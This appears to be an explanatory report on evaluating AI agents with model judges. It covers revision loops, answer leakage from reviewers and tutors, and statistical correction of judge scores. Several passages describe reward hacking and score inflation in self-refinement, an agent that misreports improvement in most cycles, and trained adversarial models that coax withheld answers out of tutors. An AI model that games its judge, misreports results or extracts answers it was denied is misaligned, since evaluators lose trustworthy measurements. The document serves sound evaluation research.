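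| Feedback | Fall in similarity to the original paper |
|---|---|
| "Revise your proposal: write an improved version." | 0.045 |
| Comments from a GPT-4o reviewer | 0.063 |
| The measured distance, with advice to move further or closer | 0.087 |

The neutral instruction therefore accounted for about 70% of the reviewer's apparent effect and half of the distance feedback's. Both kinds of feedback also beat the neutral instruction on 150 new papers, so the feedback itself had some effect. But a proposal that moves further from its source isn't necessarily better. Aguilar Martín found no clear evidence that feedback turned the proposals towards the later papers any more than neutral revision did.

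### Retrying until the judge accepts

Without a checker, a judge often decides when the loop ends. Suppose an agent produces a good output in 20% of its attempts, and the judge passes 90% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones. Shi and colleagues measured several higher false pass rates. The agent restarts each task from scratch until an output passes.

- Good outputs that pass: 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of attempts
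- Bad outputs that pass: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of attempts
- All outputs that pass: 38% of attempts

The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.62ⁿ, which rises with n, but the share of accepted outputs that are good stays at 18/38 = 47%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted output | Accepted and good | Accepted and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 76% | 36% | 40% |
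| 5 | 91% | 43% | 48% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% | 52% |

The retries raise the share of tasks with a good accepted output from 18% to 47%. But a developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would think the agent had solved almost every task. A stricter judge would help more than extra attempts. If it passed only 5% of bad outputs, 82% of the accepted outputs would be good, and ten attempts would still get 92% of tasks accepted.

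The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice an agent may always succeed at some tasks and never at others. If it always does good work on 20% of the tasks and bad work on the rest, and the judge's errors remain independent, ten attempts get about 95% of tasks accepted, but only 21% of the accepted outputs are good. The agent usually passes the easy tasks straight away, so later attempts mostly give the judge more chances to accept bad work on the hard ones.

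### When revision suits the judge

Revision adds another problem because the agent changes its work to address the judge's comments, which can miss the main error. Suppose the agent answers the lease question with the cash paid instead of the expense, and the judge also confuses the two. The judge asks for clearer headings and a mention of IFRS 16. The agent adds both and the score rises, but the answer still wrongly gives the expense as $3,000.

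Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found this pattern in essay editing. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, another copy revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Three human annotators then graded each version against the same rubric, without seeing the other versions.

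When GPT-3.5 both revised the essays and judged them, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one published example, the first revision paraphrased the essay almost sentence by sentence and added no new events, yet the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. Two closing sentences about the importance of leadership then helped raise the score for depth from 7 to 9.

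Another GPT-3.5 judge, which was given each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model's general preferences in essays can't explain the inflation on their own. The gap between model and human scores was clear when the writer and the judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and both models are now very old.

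Judges can still disagree widely with newer models. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), models wrote sets of four sentences for psychology experiments, ranging from plausible to implausible. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball. The models revised their sets over up to three rounds of comments from a GPT-5.1 judge. GPT-5.1 gave a top rating to 28.3% of the sets from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before revision and 74.8% after. A Qwen judge that had taken no part in the revisions gave a top rating to 51.7% before and 48.7% after.

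The Qwen judge did rate other models' sets much higher after revision, but it had supplied the comments for those revisions. For one small model, the share it rated highest rose from 11.7% to 66.7%. This looks like score inflation, although the Qwen judge may have missed real improvements. GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about plausibility as well as they agreed with each other, but the Qwen judge didn't. Baghel and colleagues conclude that the revisions helped. Human ratings of the same sets before and after revision would show whether they did.

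A loop can also remove real errors while pushing the work towards an odd standard. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used model judges to check medical notes that a small model had written from doctor-patient conversations. The judges accepted 26.8% of the first drafts and 83.2% within five rounds. They also counted 6 serious fabrications instead of 26. But the notes' overlap with reference notes, measured by shared word sequences, fell from 0.536 to 0.502.

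The reference notes themselves passed only 32.4% of the time. The judges required a note to cover 90% of the key facts, but the reference notes covered 82.5% on average, so the loop rewarded notes that listed more key facts than the references did. Word overlap with the references fell, so higher acceptance can't be taken as greater similarity to them. The lower overlap doesn't prove that the notes got worse, because a useful extra fact also lowers it.

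### Where criticism has helped

The results are most encouraging when the review calls for new evidence and the agent can gather it. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of which a leading conference had rejected. In each of five rounds, the agent could change the code, run experiments and rewrite the paper. A model reviewer then read the new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores.

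The reviewer's scores rose much more when the agent saw its comments than in a control where the agent received the same general instruction every round. A separate model reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, also gave higher scores to later versions. But Vats and colleagues didn't have this second reviewer score the control's work, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the improvement came from the first reviewer's comments.

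The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea. The second figure is low partly because Vats and colleagues told the agent to keep the paper's central contribution. Even so, it suggests that revision is less likely to fix a weak idea, since another experiment can't make an unoriginal idea original.

Evidence from human experts is weaker. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts chose the best of several versions of an answer. When they chose a version that a model had revised in response to criticism, 52% thought it needed no more work, compared with 42% when they chose an original. The difference could easily be due to chance.

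### Designing a loop

#### When to stop

A fixed limit of a few rounds is a reasonable default, because most of the gains in Cupiał and colleagues' study came early and each extra round gives the judge another chance to pass bad work. Letting the agent decide when to stop is risky. In *RefineBench* (2025), models that revised their own answers usually stopped after three or four turns, although even the best model met the checklist on fewer than 32% of tasks after five. Models that continued longer didn't reliably do better.

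The latest draft also isn't always the best. Park and Choi had an agent edit a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed level or fell. A loop that relied on these claims ended 19% below the best result it had reached. When a stronger model reviewed the page and the changes, 44% of the changes it accepted still made the result worse.

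The loop did better when it kept only changes that increased the measured sign-ups. It averaged 113 sign-ups when the agent saw the numbers and 110 when the agent saw only whether each change had been accepted, which suggests that rejecting bad changes mattered more than detailed feedback. This was a small pilot with one agent, but saving every draft is easy and lets an evaluator go back to an earlier one.

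#### What to send back

A reviewer should report specific faults and the evidence for each, since false complaints caused most of the harm in Kumar and colleagues' review loops. Giving the model only a score from 1 to 5 helped less than telling it to revise without any feedback. Acting only on a poorly informed judge's most serious complaint reduced the harm by about 60%.

Software can also protect the parts that are already good. Fatehi and colleagues found that telling their small model to leave good sections alone didn't work, so they replaced only the sections a judge had criticised and copied the others unchanged from the previous draft.

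#### Who gives the final verdict

The reviewer whose comments shaped the work shouldn't also decide whether it improved. A separate judge can grade the first and last drafts in random order, without seeing the comments, earlier scores or any sign of which draft is newer. The judge should come from a different model family than the reviewer if possible. Different models still share many errors, so people should also grade a sample.

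An outside judge sometimes confirms the improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a loop that revised an agent's instructions instead of a single output. On 12 tasks that the loop hadn't used, the gain was 0.069 with judges from the model family that guided the revisions and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, which is from another family.

The final evaluation should also include a version of the agent that retries without criticism, with the same number of attempts, and report the score of the first draft. Otherwise an agent with ten attempts may look better than one with a single attempt only because it had more chances.

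#### Fresh tasks and criteria

A loop that revises an agent's instructions or code needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used to make the revisions. In *Reels-RSI* (2026), a loop revised a program that makes explainer videos. The new version scored 3.5 points higher than the old one on the topics used for tuning but 1.9 points lower on new topics.

When the loop revises a single report, the evaluator can reserve some criteria for the final judge. For the lease, the reviewer might comment on the calculation and the accrual, while the final judge also checks whether the agent advised Abigail to do anything improper, such as backdating an invoice. Essential requirements still belong in the agent's instructions, so that it doesn't fail for breaking a rule it was never given. If the agent revises its work using the final judge's findings, the evaluator needs new criteria for the next verdict.

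## How does a reviewer who knows the answer give it away?

A reference answer should help a reviewer find real faults, just as it helps a judge. A reviewer with the expert's lease calculation in its prompt can see that an expense of $3,000 is wrong, and probably why.

A reviewer who knows the answer can reveal it to the agent in comments. If the reviewer writes that the expense should be $7,875, the agent's next answer will be correct, but it will show only that the agent can copy a number. Such a comment is a leak, meaning that it gives the agent information about the reference answer and spares it the work the evaluator wanted to measure.

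### How much a comment gives away

Leaks come in degrees. Here are three comments a reviewer might make on the cash answer:

| Comment | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|
| "Accrue $4,875." | Copy the accrual, then add the $3,000 already paid to get the expense |
| "Your expense is $4,875 too low." | Add $4,875 to $3,000 |
| "Compare the period used with the cash paid." | Realise that the expense depends on use, then do the whole calculation |

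A reviewer who writes "Accrue $4,875" states part of the answer. "Your expense is $4,875 too low" leaves out the correct figure, $7,875, but the agent can get it by adding $4,875 to its own figure. "Compare the period used with the cash paid" only diagnoses the mistake. But any current model can do the arithmetic, and the hard part of the task is noticing that cash and cost differ. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent would notice that by itself, even the diagnosis reveals most of what is being tested.

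Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines leaks similarly for AI tutors. A tutor's reply leaks if it reveals the answer or the decisive calculation, or if it narrows the search so much that the student no longer has to work out the key step.

A hint can raise a model's score even if it leaves out the final answer. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a worked solution, reworded to leave out the answer, and varied how much they showed. They wanted to forecast the scores of larger models, but their results also apply to leaks. Accuracy rose smoothly as the models saw more of the solution, slowly at first and faster once they could see most of it, so the effect of a partial leak depends on which steps it contains.

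Published leak rates are hard to compare because researchers define leaks differently. The checking prompt in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) flags a hint only if it states the answer or an equivalent value, and passes "partial setups". *In-Place Feedback* (2025) also counts only explicit revelations. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) is stricter and includes key intermediate results and components of the answer, so "20 + 4" is a leak when the answer is 24. If the answer is $7,875, a checker using either of the first two definitions would probably pass "your expense is $4,875 too low", but one using the *EduFair-Bench* definition should flag it.

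### Pass-or-fail verdicts leak too

A reviewer that reports only whether each attempt passed also helps the agent rule out wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and the agent guesses at random, never repeating a wrong guess. Its chance of having found the answer is 25% after one attempt, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four, although it has learned nothing about the subject.

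*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared bare verdicts with comments from a reviewer that had the answer. Each model had up to ten attempts after its first answer. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% when told only "The answer is wrong!" and 96.5% with the informed comments. Crossing off failed options would have given 100%, but the models didn't do this reliably. On other multiple-choice questions, they often returned to one or two options that had already failed, and scores rose when the researchers discarded answers that a model had already tried.

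Eliminating wrong answers is nearly useless on AIME, a mathematics competition where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The same model scored about 47% there with bare verdicts and 73.3% with informed comments, a difference of eight problems out of 30. Some of that difference may come from leaks, because Jiang and colleagues' software masked the final answer when it appeared in full but left the intermediate steps visible.

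There is an upper limit to what bare verdicts can reveal. If a loop allows K rounds and stops at the first pass, it can end in only K + 1 ways: a pass in one of the K rounds, or no pass at all. Therefore

information from verdicts ≤ log₂(K + 1) bits

where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Three rounds carry at most 2 bits and ten rounds at most 3.5. If the judge instead reports m separate pass-or-fail criteria, each round has 2ᵐ possible results, and the limit rises to

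information from separate criteria ≤ mK bits

Ten rounds of itemised results from the five-line lease rubric could convey up to 50 bits. Identifying an unknown whole-dollar expense between $0 and $21,000 takes about 14.4 bits, so the itemised results could in principle reveal it, but ten bare verdicts, at one bit each, can't.

Itemised results usually reveal much less than they could, because failing the expense line ten times rules out only ten figures. "Too high" or "too low" is far more informative. Each reply halves the remaining range, so 15 guesses are enough to find any whole-dollar amount up to $21,000. Kadir tried this trick and 11 others on tutors. It was the hardest to stop, and still produced leaks in 4 of 40 conversations after a filter had checked every reply.

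The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. One line of the lease rubric deducts points for treating the cash paid as the year's expense. If the agent can read that line and see that it lost the points, it knows exactly what it did wrong.

### When the teacher has the answer

The gains from feedback described earlier came from teachers who did not have the solution. Cupiał and colleagues also tested teachers who had the answer and were told not to reveal it. Four Gemma 4 models acted as both students and teachers, and could see up to five earlier rounds. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the ten attempts. For Codeforces, the teacher received a correct program instead of an answer.

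| Problems | Teacher without the answer | Teacher with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 30.3% | 32.8% |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | 55.6% |

Giving the teacher the answer made a large difference only on Linguini, the puzzles about unfamiliar languages. After ten attempts, students had solved 19.5% of these puzzles with a teacher who didn't have the answer and 46.3% with one who did. Cupiał and colleagues think the answer helps when the teacher would otherwise be unsure what the correction is. On Codeforces, by contrast, every teacher could already see how the student's program had failed its tests. But the gain on Linguini could also come from teachers leaking the answer, since leaks would help most on puzzles that students rarely solve alone.

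To check for leaks, the researchers gave another model the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's message, and asked it whether the teacher had revealed confidential information that made the problem trivial. The model found leaks in at most 5% of messages.

Even a rate this low could explain the gain on Linguini, because a student who needs all ten attempts receives nine messages. If each message has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

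1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

With uninformed teachers, 80.5% of the puzzles remained unsolved. If leaks occurred in 37% of those and always led to a solution, accuracy would rise by about 30 percentage points, slightly more than the actual gain of 26.8. With a 2% chance of a leak per message, the rise would be about 13 points, half the actual gain.

These assumptions are generous. Leaks may cluster in a few conversations, and students don't always use what they are told. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the strongest models still missed some questions after ten rounds of informed comments, mostly because they failed to act on clear feedback. The leak check also covered only one student model, while the accuracy figures are averages over 16 student-teacher pairs. The check therefore can't show how much of the gain came from leaks rather than better diagnosis.

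#### What a check of single messages misses

A reviewer can give away the answer over several rounds, even if each comment looks harmless. The reviewer might write "spread the payments over 24 months" in one round, "count nine months of use" in the next and "subtract what she has paid" in the third. A checker that reads each comment separately could pass all three, although together they give the whole calculation.

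A reviewer can also give away the work in one message without stating the answer. Cupiał and colleagues published an example from ARC-AGI1, where the student has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The student had worked out that the output was a cross made from four copies of a shape, but had turned the copies the wrong way. The teacher told it exactly how to rotate each one, and the student's next answer was right. The message didn't include the finished grid, but it supplied the missing part of the rule, and finding the rule is most of the puzzle.

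Model checkers can also miss leaks that people notice. Kadir had three people rate 240 tutor replies, some of them filtered. In the 236 cases where the raters reached a clear majority, they found 48 leaks. A panel of three Gemini models caught about five of these. The raters often disagreed, with kappas from 0.24 to 0.63, so it isn't always clear what counts as a leak.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, read all 222 comments that GPT-5 wrote on multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 was not supposed to reveal the answers, but 29 comments (13%) suggested them indirectly. Eighteen of the 29 came from two of the six feedback styles, one that gave concrete steps for revision and one that covered every part of the reasoning. The qualities that make a comment useful therefore also make it more likely to give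 away the answer.

### Students who try to get the answer

Tutors have a harder task than most reviewers because some students want the answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutor models the solutions to school mathematics problems and told them not to reveal the answers. A second model played a student trying to get the answer, either with instructions alone or after training on examples of such conversations. The researchers also tested two defences against the trained student. One used a checker to find leaks and another model to rewrite any reply that contained one. The other required the tutor to reason about its teaching before replying. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor stated the answer.

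| Tutor | Instructed student | Trained student | Trained student, replies checked | Trained student, tutor reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4% | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 82% | 61% | 38% |

The instructed student made the tutors look safer than they were. In 61% to 75% of conversations, the student gave the answer itself, usually after following the tutor's hints. A low leak rate with a cooperative agent is therefore weak evidence that the rate would stay low with an agent that has learned to seek the answer. An agent could learn to do this if a developer rewards it for passing.

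These figures count only replies that state the final answer. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much better at withholding answers than the older models in the table, but its hints were sometimes too transparent.

#### Answers in instalments

Students can also collect an answer over several sessions. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) tested a trick in which the student asks for a worked solution to a "practice" problem that is the assigned problem with different numbers. One small tutor model leaked the method on 58% of these requests, and another leaked it on all of them. Checking each reply, or everything said in the current session, did not reduce the leaks, because the worked solution contained none of the assigned problem's figures.

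Muttineni and colleagues' defence is a ledger of the results and methods that each student has seen. Before the tutor sends a reply, software works out which steps the student could now complete:

derivable steps = disclosed results + steps whose inputs are derivable and whose method the tutor has shown

The software blocks any reply that would let the student derive the final answer, or more than half of the steps it hasn't yet done alone. Suppose the agent in the lease task has already seen, on another lease, how to multiply a monthly expense by the months of use and subtract the cash paid. A comment that gives the monthly expense of $875 would then let it derive both $7,875 and $4,875, so the software would block the comment.

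The ledger reduced leaks through practice problems to 8% and 18%, and simulated honest students still finished 98% of their problems. Against students who asked for one step per session, the ledger did no better than checking each session alone. The test used only four-step arithmetic problems, and listing the steps of a market report would be much harder. But agents that keep notes between tasks create a similar risk, since a comment on one task can give away the method for the next.

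### Keeping the reference from the reviewer

A reviewer can't reveal a reference answer it wasn't given. In the mathematics experiments of *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), the reviewer receives only the question and one attempt. It points to the first false or unjustified step, explains the problem and suggests what to reconsider, without giving an answer of its own.

A reviewer without the reference answer is worse at diagnosing errors on tasks it can't do itself, as on the Linguini puzzles. On other tasks, withholding the reference may make little difference to the quality of the feedback. In Kadir's study, the panel of models found leaks in 19 of 599 replies from a tutor without a reference and in 181 of 599 from a tutor with one, and rated the two almost equally helpful. But the tutors used different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the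 effect of the reference. Even without the reference, a strong reviewer may solve the task itself and pass on the solution, and the final score then measures the agent and the reviewer together.

Another option is to have a judge with the reference return only "pass" or "fail", and have a separate reviewer write the comments without seeing the reference. The reference can then influence the agent only through the verdicts, which carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits.

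*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system with a similar separation. One reviewer compares the draft with its sources, while another judges the argument without access to the sources. The software enforces this through access rights, which are safer than instructions because no prompt can make a model reveal a file it can't open. The results, from 474 tasks, don't show how well the separation prevents leaks. The paper has no comparison without it, and the system is designed to protect independent judgement rather than a secret answer.

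### Restricting the comments

A filter lets the reviewer keep the reference and blocks comments that reveal too much. Kadir's strictest filter reduced the number of replies the panel flagged from 181 to 0. But it did so by replacing 581 of the 599 replies with standard text, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. In a separate test of the filter, human raters still found leaks in 16 of 119 filtered replies, compared with 32 of 117 unfiltered ones.

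Filters based on fixed rules can also fail on unfamiliar wording. After Kadir adjusted the rules to 200 test cases, they classified every case correctly. On 200 new cases with disguised answers, they caught none of the 100 leaks. A model that checked the meaning of each reply caught 83 of them.

If a filter replaces nearly every comment, it may be better to use fixed comments from the start. Kadir defined five categories of reply:

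- Ask for the student's next step.
- Point to a subgoal or a distinction, without the decisive calculation.
- State a general concept, without applying it to the problem.
- Name a procedure and let the student carry it out.
- Give the full answer, but only with permission from a teacher or the platform.

Using only standard replies from the second category worked better than the strict filter. These replies were slightly more helpful (1.37), and at least one of the three panel models flagged 54 of them, compared with 237 of the filtered replies. For the lease, such a reply might be "distinguish the payment dates from the period of use".

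Fixed comments also limit how much the reviewer can reveal. A reviewer that picks one of four comments whose wording never changes can pass on at most two bits of information per round. But fixed comments can't describe an unexpected mistake, so they suit tasks with a few common errors better than long reports, where the agent needs to be told which paragraph is wrong.

### Testing what the agent can do alone

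An evaluator can also score the first attempt separately and accept that later attempts may be affected by leaks. This takes almost no extra work, and the reviewer's comments can't have influenced the first score unless the agent remembers earlier tasks. But that score doesn't measure whether the agent can use feedback, which may be what the evaluator wants to know.

Scores for later attempts should come with a clear description of the help the agent received. In *Bregman Tilting*'s programming experiments, the feedback shows the expected output for tests that also count towards the grade. The paper therefore says the result measures how well a method uses feedback, not whether its programs would pass unseen tests.

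A new task of the same kind can show whether the agent learned anything it can reuse. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test in a system that assesses research proposals. A teacher model receives evidence from after a proposal was written, such as citations, and uses it to revise the assessor's rubric, rules and notes. The system rejects any revision that contains a reference answer or a later outcome. It tests the rest on proposals the teacher didn't use and keeps only the revisions that meet a set standard.

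In the lease example, the evaluator could remove the comments and give the agent another lease with different figures. An agent that had only copied $4,875 would fail, but one that had received the full method could pass by repeating the steps, as with Muttineni and colleagues' practice problems.

A better final task changes the structure as well as the numbers. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in advance to use printers for 24 months from 1 October 2023. The expense for the year ending 31 December is 3 × $500 = $1,500. The remaining $10,500 is a prepayment, so there is nothing to accrue. An agent that has learned to match cost to use can solve this, but one that has memorised "multiply, then accrue the difference" will probably get it wrong. The drawback is that an expert has to write a second reference answer.

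## How can a judge be checked and its scores corrected?

Suppose a company uses a model judge to pass or fail thousands of lease calculations by several agents. If experts grade a few hundred of the same calculations, the company can find out how often the judge is wrong. It can then use those error rates to estimate how many of all the calculations are really good.

### Building a sample with known verdicts

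1. Draw outputs at random from the work the judge will grade. Include every agent under comparison and both easy and hard tasks.
2. Have at least two experts grade each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's name.
3. Measure how well the experts agree, using kappa to allow for chance, and settle the cases on which they differ.
4. Use part of the sample to improve the judge's prompt, and keep the rest for the final measurement.
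5. On the outputs kept back, count the judge's false passes and false fails, both overall and for each agent and difficulty level.

The split in step 4 matters because a prompt tuned on 50 outputs may work better on those 50 than on others. Google's Chrome for Developers lesson *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* also recommends refining the prompt until the judge matches the human verdicts, then testing it on new inputs.

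The breakdown in step 5 matters because an average can hide large differences. A judge that passes 10% of bad outputs on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones has a false pass rate of 25% on an even mix of the two. That figure would greatly underestimate the rate on a benchmark of hard tasks.

The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad outputs it fails. A judge that passes 90 of 100 good outputs and fails 75 of 100 bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75.

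Both figures are estimates. If the experts found m bad outputs and the judge failed a share q of them, the 95% margin of error for specificity is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) / m)

With a specificity of 0.75, the margin of error is ±19 percentage points for 20 bad outputs, ±8 for 100 and ±4 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. If an agent rarely fails, a random sample of its work may contain too few bad outputs, and the evaluator will need a larger sample. Adding outputs because the judge marked them as bad would make the judge appear to catch more bad work than it does.

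### Correcting the pass rate

The outputs a judge passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here is the correction for two agents, using the judge above:

| Agent | Observed pass rate | Calculation | Corrected pass rate |
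|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 | 23% |
| B | 50% | (0.50 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.65 | 38% |

Agent A's result can be checked with an example of 1,000 outputs, of which 231 are good. The judge passes about 208 of the good ones and 192 of the 769 bad ones, or 400 in total, so nearly half of its passes are wrong.

Correcting the scores widens the gap between the agents from 10 points to 15 because the judge's errors make agents look more alike. The judge passes some bad work, which helps weak agents more, and fails some good work, which hurts strong agents more. With this judge, the two effects cancel out at a true pass rate of 71%. An agent that never made a mistake would score only 90%.

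Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to model judges and worked out the uncertainty of the result:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity measured on m₁ good outputs, and q₀ is specificity measured on m₀ bad outputs. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term, so the number of human labels sets a limit on precision. If the judge has graded so many outputs that the first term is negligible, agent A's 23% has these margins:

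| Good outputs labelled | Bad outputs labelled | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | ±21 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | 400 | ±5 points |

Lee and colleagues recommend collecting more labels for whichever kind of output adds more uncertainty, which is more efficient than an even split. For agent A, their rule would divide 200 labels into about 141 for bad outputs and 59 for good ones, which reduces the margin to ±9 points.

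In their simulations, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, the 95% intervals around the corrected scores contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected scores almost never did. The correction also reduced the average error for all six models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But the intervals for those models were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models that perform similarly.

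#### Is the judge worth using?

Anyone with 200 expert labels could also just report the experts' pass rate. If the labels cover a random sample of agent A's work, that rate has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The corrected judge score has a wider margin, about ±9 points, because the judge's thousands of extra verdicts don't make up for the uncertainty about its error rates.

Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for its corrected scores to be more precise than human verdicts alone. By their formula, a judge that recognises good and bad work equally well must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to improve precision. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

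The correction is therefore most useful when the evaluator can reuse one set of labels for many agents.

### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is hardly better than chance, because the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then close to zero. In Im's customer-service study, the judge passed nearly everything, and its denominator was about 0.063 when measured against the state check. Dividing by 0.063 turns a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of about 16 points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge above passed only 20% of an agent's outputs, the corrected rate would be −8%, which suggests that the sample was unlucky or that the error rates don't apply to this agent.

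Reusing one agent's labels to correct another's scores is risky because the judge may make more errors on one agent's work than on the other's. Suppose agents B and C both have an observed pass rate of 50%, and the judge's sensitivity (the share of good work it passes) is 0.90 for both. C's mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's specificity (the share of bad work it fails) is 0.75 for B and 0.60 for C. Using B's error rates for both agents would give each a corrected pass rate of 38%. With the error rates for C's own work, C's true pass rate is (0.50 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 20%.

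*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a more extreme case with real models. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
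| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Gemma was the better model, but both judges favoured Qwen, and the shared correction made this error two to three times as large. The corrected confidence intervals also excluded zero, so a reader would have had no warning that the result was wrong. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. For Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

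Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each agent and reporting the difference between agents, with a confidence interval. With Mistral Large as the judge, the value was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear reason not to use the same correction for both. A shared correction can also mislead when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference between the values was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, even though the models were almost equally accurate.

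A judge's error rate can differ between agents because of self-preference. It can also differ because newer agents make subtler mistakes, which misled the Center for AI Safety's automated judge.

### Combining many judge verdicts with a few human ones

A method called prediction-powered inference doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the experts' on a labelled sample, then adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by that amount:

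estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled outputs

Suppose the judge passes 50% of 5,000 outputs. On a random 200 of them, it passes 52% and the experts pass 40%. The estimate is 50% + (40% − 52%) = 38%.

A refinement called PPI++ depends less on weak judges. It starts from the experts' rate and uses the judge only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

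estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

A weight λ of 1 gives the same 38%. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0 and the estimate stays close to the experts' 40%. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, λ would be about 0.62 here, giving an estimate of 38.8%. With enough judge verdicts, the 200 labels would be about as informative as 340 labels without a judge.

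Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested. On the mathematics questions, its estimates were within about 1.3 points of the true difference. On biology, it correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points.

The labels have to come from a representative sample of the measured agent's work. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled samples that contained a larger or smaller share of good work than the rest of the outputs. The correction formula stayed unbiased because the judge's sensitivity and specificity didn't change, but prediction-powered inference became biased. An evaluator who can label a fresh random sample from each agent should therefore use PPI++. One who has to reuse old labels needs the correction formula and evidence that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

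### Separating the grader from the work

Pass rates are only one kind of result. When several graders give scores from 1 to 10, a low score may mean poor work or a strict grader. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate both effects together with a regression:

position = overall average + grader's leniency + agent's quality + this grader's preference for this agent

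The position is a point on a continuous scale. The regression also estimates the cut-offs that divide this scale into whole-number scores, so the step from 4 to 5 needn't be the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

Suppose experts give agent A an average score of 6 and agent B an average of 5, while a judge gives them 8 and 6. If the judge were only lenient, it would exceed the experts' scores by about the same amount for both agents. It exceeded them by two points for A and one for B, which suggests a preference for A. If A runs on the same model as the judge, that preference may be self-preference.

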